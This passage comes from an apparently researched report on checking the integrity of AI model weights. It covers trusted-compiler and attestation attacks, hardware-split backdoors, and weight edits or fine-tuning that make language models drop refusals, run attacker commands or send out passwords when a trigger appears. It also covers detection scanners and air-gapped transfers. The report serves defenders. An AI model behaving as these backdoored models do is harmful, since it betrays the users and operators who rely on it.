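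The check is still useful. A failure deserves investigation, and a pass rules out tampering by anyone who could change the file but not the kernel. Fooling the check through the kernel also takes work. The altered kernel has to recognise every checking program and give it the right data each time, and intruders make mistakes.

Adding another program to check the first one doesn't help, because the same kernel runs both. The chain of checks ends only at a component that people assume to be sound, which is why engineers call it a root of trust.

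### A compiler that hid its own changes

Reading the checker's source code doesn't end the regress either. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why with an attack on a compiler, the program that translates source code into the machine code a computer runs. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker edits the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
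2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source. Whenever someone compiles the clean source with the installed compiler, the new compiler contains both changes again.

The login program still accepts the secret password, and nobody can find the cause by reading the source of either program. Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that he could have altered an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels.

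A doctored compiler could target the program that verifies a model's signature instead of the login program, and make it accept one extra key. Even if the developer reviewed every line of the source before building the program and recording its hash, every later check would match because the recorded hash came from the doctored build.

Thompson's conclusion is a little too strong. David A. Wheeler later described a way to detect a hidden change in a compiler by using a second, independently written compiler. The tester builds the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the final program bit for bit with the suspect compiler. If compilation is deterministic, a hidden change shows up as a difference unless the second compiler contains the same change. The tester still has to assume that two unrelated compilers don't share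 a backdoor, but that is easier to believe than that one particular compiler has none.

### Tripwire and its read-only disk

Tripwire, a free file checker for Unix released in 1992, shows how much a careful design can achieve on an ordinary computer. Administrators had been checking for tampering by using standard commands to list files and checksums, then comparing the lists. Kim and Spafford (1994) objected in *Experiences with Tripwire* that this assumes nobody has compromised the commands. An intruder with administrator privileges could also rewrite the lists.

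Tripwire records a hash and other details of each important file in a database, then scans the files again later and reports any differences. Kim and Spafford (1993), in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, told cautious administrators to begin with a clean copy of the operating system on a machine with no network connection. After building the database, they were to move three things to read-only media:

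| Moved to read-only media | What an intruder could do if it stayed writable |
|---|---|
| The database | Replace the hash of an approved file with the hash of an altered one |
| The configuration file | Tell Tripwire to skip the altered file |
| The Tripwire program | Install a version that never reports a change |

The administrator also has to make sure that the protected copy of the program runs, not one an intruder has substituted. Tripwire does its own hashing and comparing because an intruder could also have replaced any outside program it called.

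The design worked against real intruders. By early 1994, Kim and Spafford had reports of at least seven cases in which Tripwire had alerted administrators to tampering. In at least two, intruders had replaced many system programs and libraries with malicious versions. Tripwire had also exposed a failing disk and changes that administrators had made without telling their colleagues.

The database is most exposed during updates. Files change for many legitimate reasons, so administrators have to replace the database regularly, and an intruder who is present then can add their own entries. Kim and Spafford advised shutting out all other users while installing a new database. The problem is smaller for finished weights, which need a new entry only when the organisation approves a new model.

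Read-only media cannot protect Tripwire from an altered kernel. The program on the disk may be genuine, but it relies on the machine's kernel to read the files it checks. If a file has been changed, an altered kernel can return its original contents, and Tripwire will report a match even though it is working correctly.

### Checking from somewhere else

One obvious reply to the argument is to stop using the suspect machine to check itself. How much this helps depends on how much of the machine the check still uses:

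| How the check runs | Where an attacker can still interfere |
|---|---|
| A program on read-only media, under the machine's own kernel | The kernel and everything below it |
| A whole operating system, started from read-only media | The machine's firmware |
| Another machine, reading a drive taken out of the suspect one | The drive's own firmware |
| Another machine, requesting a hash over the network | Everything on the suspect machine |

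Removing the drive and checking it on another machine gives the strongest evidence about stored files, because the check does not rely on the suspect machine's kernel or firmware. The drive could still return false data, as a reprogrammed USB stick can. The check also takes the server out of service, and it can't reveal malware that existed only in memory and was lost when the power went off.

The last row of the table shows a common mistake, which is to treat a central monitoring server as an independent check. The server collects hashes from thousands of machines, but each machine computes its own hash, so an intruder can send the approved value. The server can force a fresh calculation by sending a random number and requesting a hash of that number followed by the file. A correct answer proves only that somebody still has the genuine file. An intruder who has swapped Kimi K3's weights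 can keep the originals on a two-terabyte drive, use them to answer every challenge, and run the altered copy.

The machine that does the checking can also have an altered kernel. A second machine still helps, because an attacker then has to control both. It helps less if the same administrators run both machines from the same software image, because an insider with access to one would also have access to the other.

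### Timing the answer

Some researchers have tried to get trustworthy answers from a machine that an attacker may fully control, without adding hardware. Their idea, software-based attestation, is to give the machine a calculation it can finish on time only if nobody has tampered with the machine.

SWATT applied the idea to small embedded devices. In 2005, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, extended it to a PC with an Intel Xeon processor. A Pioneer check works like this:

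1. The verifier, on a trusted computer, sends a random number and starts a clock.
2. The suspect machine runs a checking program, which computes a checksum over its own instructions, starting from that number.
3. The machine returns the checksum. The verifier knows the right answer and how long it should take, and rejects an answer that is wrong or late.
4. The checking program then hashes the software that the verifier is interested in, together with the random number, and sends the result.
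5. It starts that software directly, with nothing else able to interrupt.

An attacker who has altered the checking program can still produce the right checksum by keeping a clean copy elsewhere in memory and reading that instead. But redirecting the reads takes extra instructions. If the unaltered program takes one second to run a ten-step loop many times, adding one step to each loop delays the answer by a tenth of a second.

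Seshadri and colleagues used Pioneer to protect a program that looks for rootkits, which are malicious changes that hide an intruder's presence. It detected every publicly known rootkit for the version of Linux they tested. It could do so only under strict assumptions, most of which would fail on a modern AI server:

| What Pioneer assumes | Why it matters | The position on an AI server |
|---|---|---|
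| The verifier knows the exact processor, clock speed and memory delay | An unexpectedly fast machine has time to spare for cheating | Achievable if the hardware records are correct |
| The machine has one processor, which runs one stream of instructions | A second stream could help to forge the answer | The processor has many cores |
| The machine can't contact any other device during the check | A faster computer could calculate the answer for it | Fast links connect it to many other machines |
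| No network card or disk controller has malicious firmware | Such devices can change memory without going through the processor | It has several such devices, as well as the GPUs |

The method also requires that nobody can write a faster version of the checking program, because an attacker could use the time saved to forge the answer. Seshadri and colleagues said they had no proof that a faster version was impossible. Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi later noted in *Conqueror* that researchers had found ways to defeat Pioneer, and that Pioneer did not account for an attacker who runs a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system.

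The best-known criticism concerns the embedded devices for which SWATT was designed. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009), in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*, observed that the existing schemes relied either on tight time limits or on leaving malware no free space to hide in. They built two general attacks:

- The first is a rootkit that uses return-oriented programming, which assembles malicious behaviour from fragments of the device's legitimate code. The malware can remove itself from the memory that the check covers and use these fragments to put itself back afterwards.
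- The second compresses the legitimate code. This frees space for the malware, which unpacks the original code when the check needs to read it.

Castelluccia and colleagues also used more specific attacks to break SWATT and a related family of schemes called ICE, and ran all their attacks on commercially available sensors. Other researchers contested some of the findings. The rootkit is the more troubling of the two general attacks because it exploits the time before and after the check, so making the checksum faster or harder to forge wouldn't stop it.

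More recent work has put the method on firmer ground. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, call SWATT and Pioneer largely heuristic because neither sets a proven lower limit on how much work a cheating device must do. Their own system builds on a mathematical model that does. It treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial and has the device evaluate it at a random point *x*, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime *p*:

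result = *v*₀ + *v*₁*x* + *v*₂*x*² + … (mod *p*)

If the memory holds 3, 1 and 4, with *x* = 2 and *p* = 17, the sum is 3 + 2 + 16 = 21 and the result is 4. If malware changes the 1 to a 5, the sum is 29 and the result is 12. The real system also scrambles each value with random numbers, so the device can't prepare an answer in advance.

The check covers all of the chip's fast internal memory, so malware has to move to slower storage outside the chip and back on every pass. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond would be easy to miss once, but it adds up to 50 milliseconds over the device's 500 passes. In Doku and Dinda's tests on an ordinary ARM processor, the system could detect malware a single instruction long, with almost no missed detections and few false alarms.

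The test took about 10 seconds to check 192 kilobytes. At that rate, checking the weights of Kimi K3 would take about two and a half years. In practice, a verifier would therefore use such a test to confirm that a small checking program is sound, then let that program hash everything else in the usual way. The verifier also needs physical possession of the device and a wired connection with very steady timing, which is reasonable for one industrial controller but difficult for a hall full of servers.

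In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) designed software-based attestation for NVIDIA's A100, a GPU that AI developers use. They say it protects code and data even if malicious code is running on both the GPU and the main processor. They present it as a complement to hardware protections, useful where those are missing or broken, and point out that it doesn't depend on a secret inside the chip that someone might extract. But an AI server often holds several identical GPUs, so any timing check on one GPU has to rule out help from the others.

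### What a hardware root of trust adds

Two of the 2009 critics, Aurélien Francillon and Daniele Perito, went on to design a scheme that adds a small amount of hardware. *SMART* (El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, 2012) presents it as a minimal root of trust for simple devices. Larger computers have TPMs for the same purpose, and some accelerators have their own equivalents.

This argument no longer holds when the machine has a hardware root of trust and the attacker controls only the kernel. A verifier on another machine checks the measurements, and the kernel can't forge them because the hardware keeps both the measurements and the signing key out of its reach. An attacker has to compromise something below the kernel, such as the first firmware to run or the chip that signs the report.

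Attestation at start-up leaves the same gap between check and use as hashing a file. Seshadri and colleagues pointed this out in 2005 when arguing for checking software while it runs. If an intruder compromises a server after it has loaded an approved kernel, its TPM will still sign the measurements taken at start-up.

Some designs for small devices also give the attestation key to ordinary firmware after start-up. In one demonstration on a microcontroller, malware infected the running device and saved a copy of the key. After a restart, it used the copy to sign clean reports that the verifier couldn't distinguish from genuine ones. Keeping the key in hardware that signs measurements but never releases it prevents this particular theft.

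Hardware is also hard to correct. Early TPMs measured software with SHA-1, and in 2005 cryptographers found that its collision resistance was weaker than intended. Seshadri and colleagues noted that owners could not change the hash function with a software update and would have to replace the hardware. This was one of their arguments for attestation in software, and it still applies to any fault built into a chip.

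### Attackers who can touch the machine

Makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so their protections may not stop a technician who opens the server, a courier who has it overnight, or a state that intercepts its delivery.

Physical attacks on confidential computing can be cheap. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and attests to what is running. BadRAM, an attack that researchers from several European universities published in December 2024, needed about $10 of equipment and brief access to a memory module. It broke AMD's protection for virtual machines and could make an altered virtual machine pass attestation.

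Two attacks from 2025 used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM cost about $50 and got past protections from both Intel and AMD on machines with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and worked with the newer DDR5. It exposed Intel processors' attestation keys, which allowed the researchers to forge reports that passed as genuine. They could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs, which relies partly on the host processor.

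AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware updates. Intel and AMD responded to the two later attacks by saying that physical attacks on memory were outside the scope of their protections. This is consistent with their published threat models, but it is awkward for customers who rent such machines because they don't want to trust the data centre's owner.

An attacker can buy a genuine server, extract its attestation key at leisure, and use the key to vouch for a different machine that runs altered software. The organisation can prevent this by checking keys against its own list of approved chips, unless the attacker can extract a key from one of those chips.

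Until chips can resist such attacks, physical security has to keep attackers away from them. Thiergart and colleagues want everyone who enters the protected areas unescorted to have the highest level of vetting, with two such people present at all times. The entrances have interlocking doors, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material. These measures don't protect against parts altered before delivery.

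### Half a backdoor in the chip

An attacker who helps design or make a chip can interfere below all software, and below the firmware that attestation measures. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) used this position to split a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. An ordinary backdoor in an image classifier is entirely in the weights. It makes the model misclassify pictures that contain a trigger, such as a small coloured square, and detection tools look for that link between the trigger and the wrong answer.

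HAMLOCK breaks the connection into two parts:

1. The attacker alters the weights of up to three neurons, the model's basic units, so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger is present. The model still classifies the picture correctly.
2. A small circuit in the chip watches for those values, by checking either one bit or the exponent of each number.
3. When it detects them, another circuit adds to the exponent of the score for the attacker's chosen answer.

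Adding 4 to an exponent multiplies a number by 16. If the correct answer scores 9 and the attacker's choice scores 1.5, the circuit raises the 1.5 to 24 and the system gives the wrong answer.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four standard image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. On an ordinary machine, the altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer for at most 0.6% of images with the trigger. On a machine with the malicious circuits, the one-neuron version succeeded every time and the three-neuron version succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than three percentage points.

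Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two tools that look for backdoored models, flagged none of the models. Tools that try to recognise suspicious inputs did no better than guessing, although some of them detected a conventional backdoor almost perfectly. Retraining the model didn't remove the attack, even when the defender had examples of the trigger. The model already classified those examples correctly, so retraining had the same effect as training on ordinary pictures and left the signal in place.

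The evidence that the circuits would escape notice is weaker. Amgain and colleagues did not manufacture a chip, but estimated the circuits' size and power use with commercial chip-design software. The circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area and, in most designs, less than 0.05% to its power use, though one design added up to 3.4%. They call the circuits practically impossible to detect because such differences disappear among normal manufacturing variations. But they ran no hardware detection tests because they judged the existing methods impractical.

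HAMLOCK's results concern image classifiers on custom chips for small devices such as sensors and cars. Amgain and colleagues left GPUs out of scope. Co-author Swarup Bhunia said in a June 2026 Help Net Security report, *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, that he expected the method to carry over to language models on custom accelerators and that his team was working on this. He recommended checking the finished silicon for malicious circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

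Attestation wouldn't expose the circuits. The chip has its genuine key and runs the approved firmware, so it signs a report that is accurate but omits the circuits. This supports Thompson's remark about lower levels and is a reason for the physical inspections in the SL5 draft.

The attack does have a weak point, because half of it is in the weights. Amgain and colleagues found that no single neuron in a conventionally backdoored model gave the circuits a clear enough signal, so the attacker has to alter particular neurons. If a manufacturer does this to a customer's model, the weights no longer match the customer's hash. In HAMLOCK's setting, the customer can't easily read the weights back from the finished device, so nobody makes the comparison. A developer that loads its own signed weights onto an accelerator can make the comparison, but it won't reveal changes the attacker made before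 the developer signed the model.

The developer can also try to catch the attack by running the same inputs through the same weights on chips from two unrelated makers. A triggered picture should get different answers on the two chips. As with Wheeler's two compilers, the developer only has to assume that the same attacker didn't reach both. But the comparison can easily miss a rare trigger, as audits of an online service can. HAMLOCK's circuits can also wait until the chip has processed a set number of inputs, so a comparison made before deployment could find no difference even if the chip misbehaves months later.

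## What a valid signature does not show

A model can pass every check on its file and still harm the people who use it. A successful check supports the claim that this is the file the signer approved. The claim that the model behaves well needs separate evidence, though people easily infer it from the first. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, in which a signer attests that a model has a particular hash, from provenance claims, in which the signer attests that a particular process produced it. Both can be true of a backdoored model, since it has a hash like any other file and some process produced it.

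### The same change before and after signing

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters when a model's weights are altered. The paper describes an attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 176 billion parameters. As the model reads text, it looks up extra values in a large built-in table, and a small set of weights controls how those values enter the calculation. The researchers retrained only that set, 32.8 million parameters or 0.019% of the model, so that a meaningless code in the prompt would switch off the model's refusals.

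They trained two altered copies and tested each on a different set of harmful requests. With the code present, the first copy gave harmful answers to 47.8% of 115 requests and the second to 64.0% of 50. Without the code, the rates were 0.9% and zero. The second copy also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original.

Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that compares the model's files with the publisher's signed manifest before loading them. It accepted the original and rejected the altered version, as any sound hash check would. But if an employee made the same change before the publisher signed the manifest, the program would accept the altered model. Fogel and colleagues say that their verifier cannot detect a model that was already malicious when someone signed it.

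Even in the first case, the manifest has to cover the whole model. BadEngram leaves the lookup table and the main body of the network unchanged, so a compromised model would pass a check limited to those parts. This could become a practical problem if developers distribute such memory components separately from the rest of the model.

### Seven neurons and a rented GPU

A backdoor can need a much smaller change than BadEngram's. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Lazarus rewrites a few neurons that contribute almost nothing to the model's normal output so that, when a trigger appears, they make the model write the attacker's command. The number of neurons limits the length of the command but hardly limits the damage, because a short command can download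 and run a longer program.

In the main test, the researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with eight billion parameters. A neuron in a model of this size typically has about 12,000 weights, so the edit would cover roughly 84,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total. They fitted the edit with 23 examples. The altered model predicted the complete command in at least 98.8% of recorded tasks that contained the trigger, and in none of those without it.

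TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes a separate demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers. He changed ten neurons in the same model and asked it to repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

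The attack is less reliable on a larger model and with unfamiliar command formats. On Qwen3.6-27B, it succeeded 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. Agent programs also require commands in different formats, and one edit designed to work across several formats succeeded 40% of the time with a format it had not been fitted to. These figures come from predictions on recorded tasks, so the rates for agents working freely could differ.

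An attacker may not need much expertise. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea of the backdoor technique on its own in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor cheaply. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes a test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The company fine-tuned the model on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. This took about two and a half hours on one rented GPU and cost about $8, within a total budget of less than $50. The model issued the malicious command in all 50 tests with the trigger and chose the correct action in all 50 without it. When ProjectDiscovery ran it through Codex,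 OpenAI's coding tool, the model sent out a project's passwords and keys as soon as the trigger appeared.

The command in this test fetched its instructions from a web address that the company controlled. An attacker who did the same could change what the backdoor does months after a customer installs the model, and the weights would still match their hash however often the customer checked.

### Are edited weights easy to spot?

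A direct edit to a model's weights can be too small to notice in an error score. Zeng and colleagues measured how much Lazarus changed a model's predictions on text without the trigger. With the full set of training examples, the edit made the average token in the original model's own answers only about 0.2% less likely. An edited version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, but each model had only one attempt per task, so chance could easily explain the gap. Banerjee and Aarne consider direct edits easy to detect, but they base this on two crude examples, zeroed weights and random noise, which damage the whole model and do far more harm than Lazarus.

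Clumsier versions do fit Banerjee and Aarne's description. Before the researchers refined the edit to Nemotron, it made the average token about 94% less likely, which users would notice at once. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise reports that simple backdoor techniques often leave models too damaged to deploy. In some of its test models, the ordinary safeguards became much easier to bypass through prompting. Banerjee and Aarne's judgement thus holds for clumsy backdoors as well as crude sabotage, but not for edits designed to preserve normal behaviour.

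A defender with a clean original can still find Lazarus easily by comparing the weights one by one. According to Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. If an insider makes the edit just before release, the developer's last signed checkpoint can serve as the original, provided that someone compares the released weights with it.

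Without an original to compare against, detection is much less certain. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models up to two hours to examine each of 114 edited and 103 clean models. They also built a statistical test based on five features of the weights and tried it on 35 edited and 31 clean models from the same collection.

| Detector | Edited models it flagged | Clean models it flagged |
|---|---|---|
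| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Statistical test | 91.4% | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra gave a verdict on almost none of the clean models, so it could flag a model but could not clear one for use. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but it also cleared 41% of the edited ones.

The statistical test has the best detection rate, but its false alarms would be a serious problem when scanning many models. If a model-sharing site scanned 10,000 models, ten of which contained this backdoor, the test would flag nine of the ten and about 970 clean models at the reported rates, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The test has also been tried only on Lazarus edits to three base models, and an attacker could run the same test and adjust the edit until it passed.

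Comparing ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model with the original would reveal that someone had fine-tuned it, but publishers of fine-tuned models say so openly. Many people deliberately download "abliterated" models, which strangers have altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The weights of these models are supposed to differ from the original, so the comparison cannot separate the change the user wanted from one the publisher added. The publisher can also sign the file, and the signature will be valid.

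### Searching for the trigger

Testing a model's behaviour, the obvious alternative, is unlikely to reveal a well-chosen trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Microsoft's backdoor scanner, released in February 2026, avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on, more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner uses this as follows:

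1. It gives the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the results.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction.
4. It ranks the strings by how much they behave like triggers.

The third step relies on three signs. A trigger changes the output, usually makes it more predictable, and disturbs the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them.

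The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments often work. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A trigger that an attacker meant to be precise may therefore be easier to find by accident.

This is an advance because the scanner needs no clean original and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that it worked on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters with a low false-positive rate, but gives no detection rates. Kimi K3 is 200 times larger than the largest of these models. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of an online service can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the backdoor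 makes the model write varied but insecure code. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner also relies on the attacker having planted the backdoor by training on poisoned examples. Lazarus fits only a few neurons and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so there may be no memorised examples for the scanner to extract. ProjectDiscovery's model looks much better suited to the scanner because it has a fixed command and trigger phrase.

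Some backdoors are triggered by a property of the whole input rather than a particular string. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, which activates when the input passes a certain length. In one demonstration, once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens, a model tried to email it out in 75% of trials, although the user had typed nothing unusual. As few as 90 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports planting a backdoor in five open-weight models with the general context as its trigger. Such a trigger consists of many small cues, none of them suspicious alone, so there is no single phrase for a scanner to recover.

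### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will catch more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can promise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, meaning one that finishes in a practical amount of time as the problem grows. They gave two main constructions, for testers with different degrees of access:

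| What the tester can do | Models the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see the answers | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| Read all the weights and training data | Models trained by a simple method called random Fourier features | A problem related to lattice cryptography is too hard to solve |

The first construction uses digital signatures, as a signed manifest does. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. For nearly every input, the check fails and the classifier gives its normal answer. To activate the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the answer the attacker wants.

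A tester who found an input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers disagreed would have found a valid signature without the private key. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding such an input in any practical number of tries. But the proof covers only testers who can't look inside the model. Someone who can read all of it might recognise the part that checks signatures.

The second construction withstands that inspection. The random Fourier features method measures the data along many randomly chosen directions and trains only the final step, which combines the measurements. An attacker who controls the training chooses directions that look random but share a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the result by slightly altering an input. Telling these directions from truly random ones would require solving the lattice-related problem, which cryptographers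 believe is infeasible.

This second backdoor could survive an exact replay of the training. If the checker uses the random numbers that the attacker recorded, the replay produces the same weights, including the backdoor, and the hashes match. So the checker also has to know that the attacker didn't choose those numbers. One way to ensure this is to generate them with a standard program from a starting value that the parties pick in public.

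Neither proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a large language model from someone who can read its weights. Random Fourier features are far simpler than these models, and Lazarus shows that a practical backdoor can leave detectable traces. The proofs do show that passing every test does not establish that a model is free of backdoors. They concern only detection, so an operator might still disrupt a hidden signature by adding a little random noise to every input, without learning whether the backdoor was there.

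### A safe original and a harmful copy

A developer may test a model thoroughly, sign it and still pass on a backdoor that becomes active only when the customer converts the model. Quantisation is one conversion that can activate such a backdoor, because it rounds many different weights to the same value.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request if three of its weights add up to more than 4. Each weight is 1.4, so the total is 4.2 and the model refuses. If quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, each becomes 1, the total falls to 3, and the model complies. Real behaviour depends on far more weights, but an attacker can exploit rounding in the same way. They can prepare a model whose quantised version is harmful, then adjust the unquantised weights until the unquantised model behaves well, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. Egashira,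 Vero and colleagues demonstrated this with language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024).

A customer who checked the quantisation by repeating it from the signed original would get exactly the same file and find nothing wrong, because the conversion was done correctly and the trap was already in the original. The attacker has to anticipate which quantisation method people will use, but a few methods are very common. Test results for the original may not carry over to the quantised model, so the developer or customer has to test both.

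Adapting a model to a new task can have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports on BadBone, an attack on image classifiers. The backdoor activates only when the picture contains a trigger and the victim has adapted the model by prompt learning, a customisation method that takes little computation. Before adaptation, the trigger worked in 0.10% of cases in one test, the same as for a clean model. Afterwards, it worked close to 99% of the time.

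Researchers tested six published defences on the BadBone models before adaptation. Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six poisoned models as clean. MNTD detected the larger models of one type but missed most of the others. Another defence suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. As with HAMLOCK, the tools mostly failed because the model on its own gives correct answers for images containing the trigger.

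BadBone depends on the victim choosing prompt learning and following the supplier's instructions for matching the model's old categories to the new ones. The attacker also needs a rough idea of the victim's task. An attacker who has no contact with the victim would struggle to meet these conditions, but a supplier who advises the victim could easily meet them.

Li, Wang and colleagues describe a "Dormant Backdoor" that fine-tuning activates. They point out that researchers usually treat fine-tuning on clean data as a defence, and that earlier attacks of this kind assumed the attacker knew what data the victim would use. Fine-tuning may also fail to remove a backdoor that it doesn't activate. Help Net Security reports that MetaBackdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

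A customer who combines a signed base model with an approved adapter should test the two together before signing the combination. The test should take place after any quantisation and use the same settings as the live service.

### Why identity comes first

Signatures are still useful for establishing provenance. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models that tells organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance recommends first using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one its developer published, because no amount of behavioural testing can establish what an artefact is.

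A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If nobody recorded their hash, an attacker can replace them afterwards, and the organisation will go on relying on a report about a different model. Retesting may not reveal the replacement, since a Lazarus edit leaves most scores almost unchanged. With a recorded hash, the organisation can tie each result to an exact file and discard the result if the file changes.

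Under the guidance, organisations record an unsigned model as an open risk but can still use it. That seems reasonable for a researcher trying a new model on a machine with nothing valuable on it. An agent that can run commands and read passwords needs a stricter rule, because a single triggered command can give an attacker access to everything the agent can reach.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls that can be updated faster than a model can be retrained, including input and output filters, access limits, and human oversight. For agents, Zeng and colleagues similarly recommend withholding passwords and access to production systems unless the task requires them, logging every command and network connection, and having a person approve consequential actions. These controls can limit the damage from a backdoor that was in the model when its developer signed it.

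## Carrying weights into an isolated site

When an organisation cuts its machines off from outside networks, someone has to carry in the weights of any model it wants to run on them. OpenAI did this in May 2025 for Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a 2026 report by Joshua Keating, describes how the weights of the o3 model arrived in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. The weights were for Venado, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

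At first, scientists used the model on Venado for many kinds of research. According to Vox, the machine moved to a secure network that August so they could use it for weapons work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on the classified system. If the copy delivered in May had been altered, it would have gone with the machine into a network that holds nuclear weapons data, unless the laboratory reinstalled the model after the move.

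The briefcases and guards made it hard to steal the weights or swap the drives on the way, but they offered no protection if someone had altered the model beforehand. Neither Vox nor the laboratory describes how staff checked the drives or files on arrival.

### What published rules ask for

The draft SL5 standard requires large transfers to travel on encrypted physical media, even between a developer's own sites. Thiergart and colleagues would confine each Weight Enclave to one facility and ban direct network connections between enclaves, so any transfer above an enclave's outbound bandwidth cap would have to go by courier.

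This is a large exception to the cap. A courier who takes an hour to deliver the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 moves data at about 433 megabytes a second, more than 4,000 times the rate allowed by a cap of 100 kilobytes a second. Whoever controls the drives can therefore bring data into the enclave and also controls the fastest way to take it out.

At RAND's SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy of the weights. No more than 20 people should be able to make one.

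The most specific advice on drives comes from outside AI. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (SP 1334, 2025) is a two-page guide for operational technology, the computers that run factories and power plants. These sites have a similar problem because staff often use USB drives to bring firmware updates into isolated networks.

| Concern | NIST's guide | RAND's measures | SL5 draft |
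|---|---|---|---|
| Which devices may connect | Only media the organisation owns, labels and registers | USB ports disabled for unapproved devices, from SL3 | No wireless devices in protected areas |
| Who may move data | Named people, for stated purposes | Several approvers for each full copy of the weights, from SL3 | Two people for sensitive operations on weights |
| Protection on the way | Encryption or a locked container | Encryption, from SL2 | Encrypted media with "appropriate physical safeguards" |
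| What is on the drive | A malware scan before and after use | Software to detect and block malicious code | A separate staging area, automated screening and human review |
| Whether files have changed | A hash or checksum comparison | Regular comparison of security software with a protected copy, from SL3 | Signed code only, inside Weight Enclaves |

Most of these measures guard against malware or theft. Of the 19 main recommendations in NIST's guide, only one is to check that files have arrived unchanged. The guide allows an ordinary checksum, which an attacker could forge, and does not specify where the reference value should come from. When NIST announced the guide, it described the danger as an infected USB device spreading malware to a control system. That is a reasonable priority for a power plant, but a site that receives model weights also faces the risk that a drive free of malware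 contains the wrong model.

### What drives have carried across air gaps

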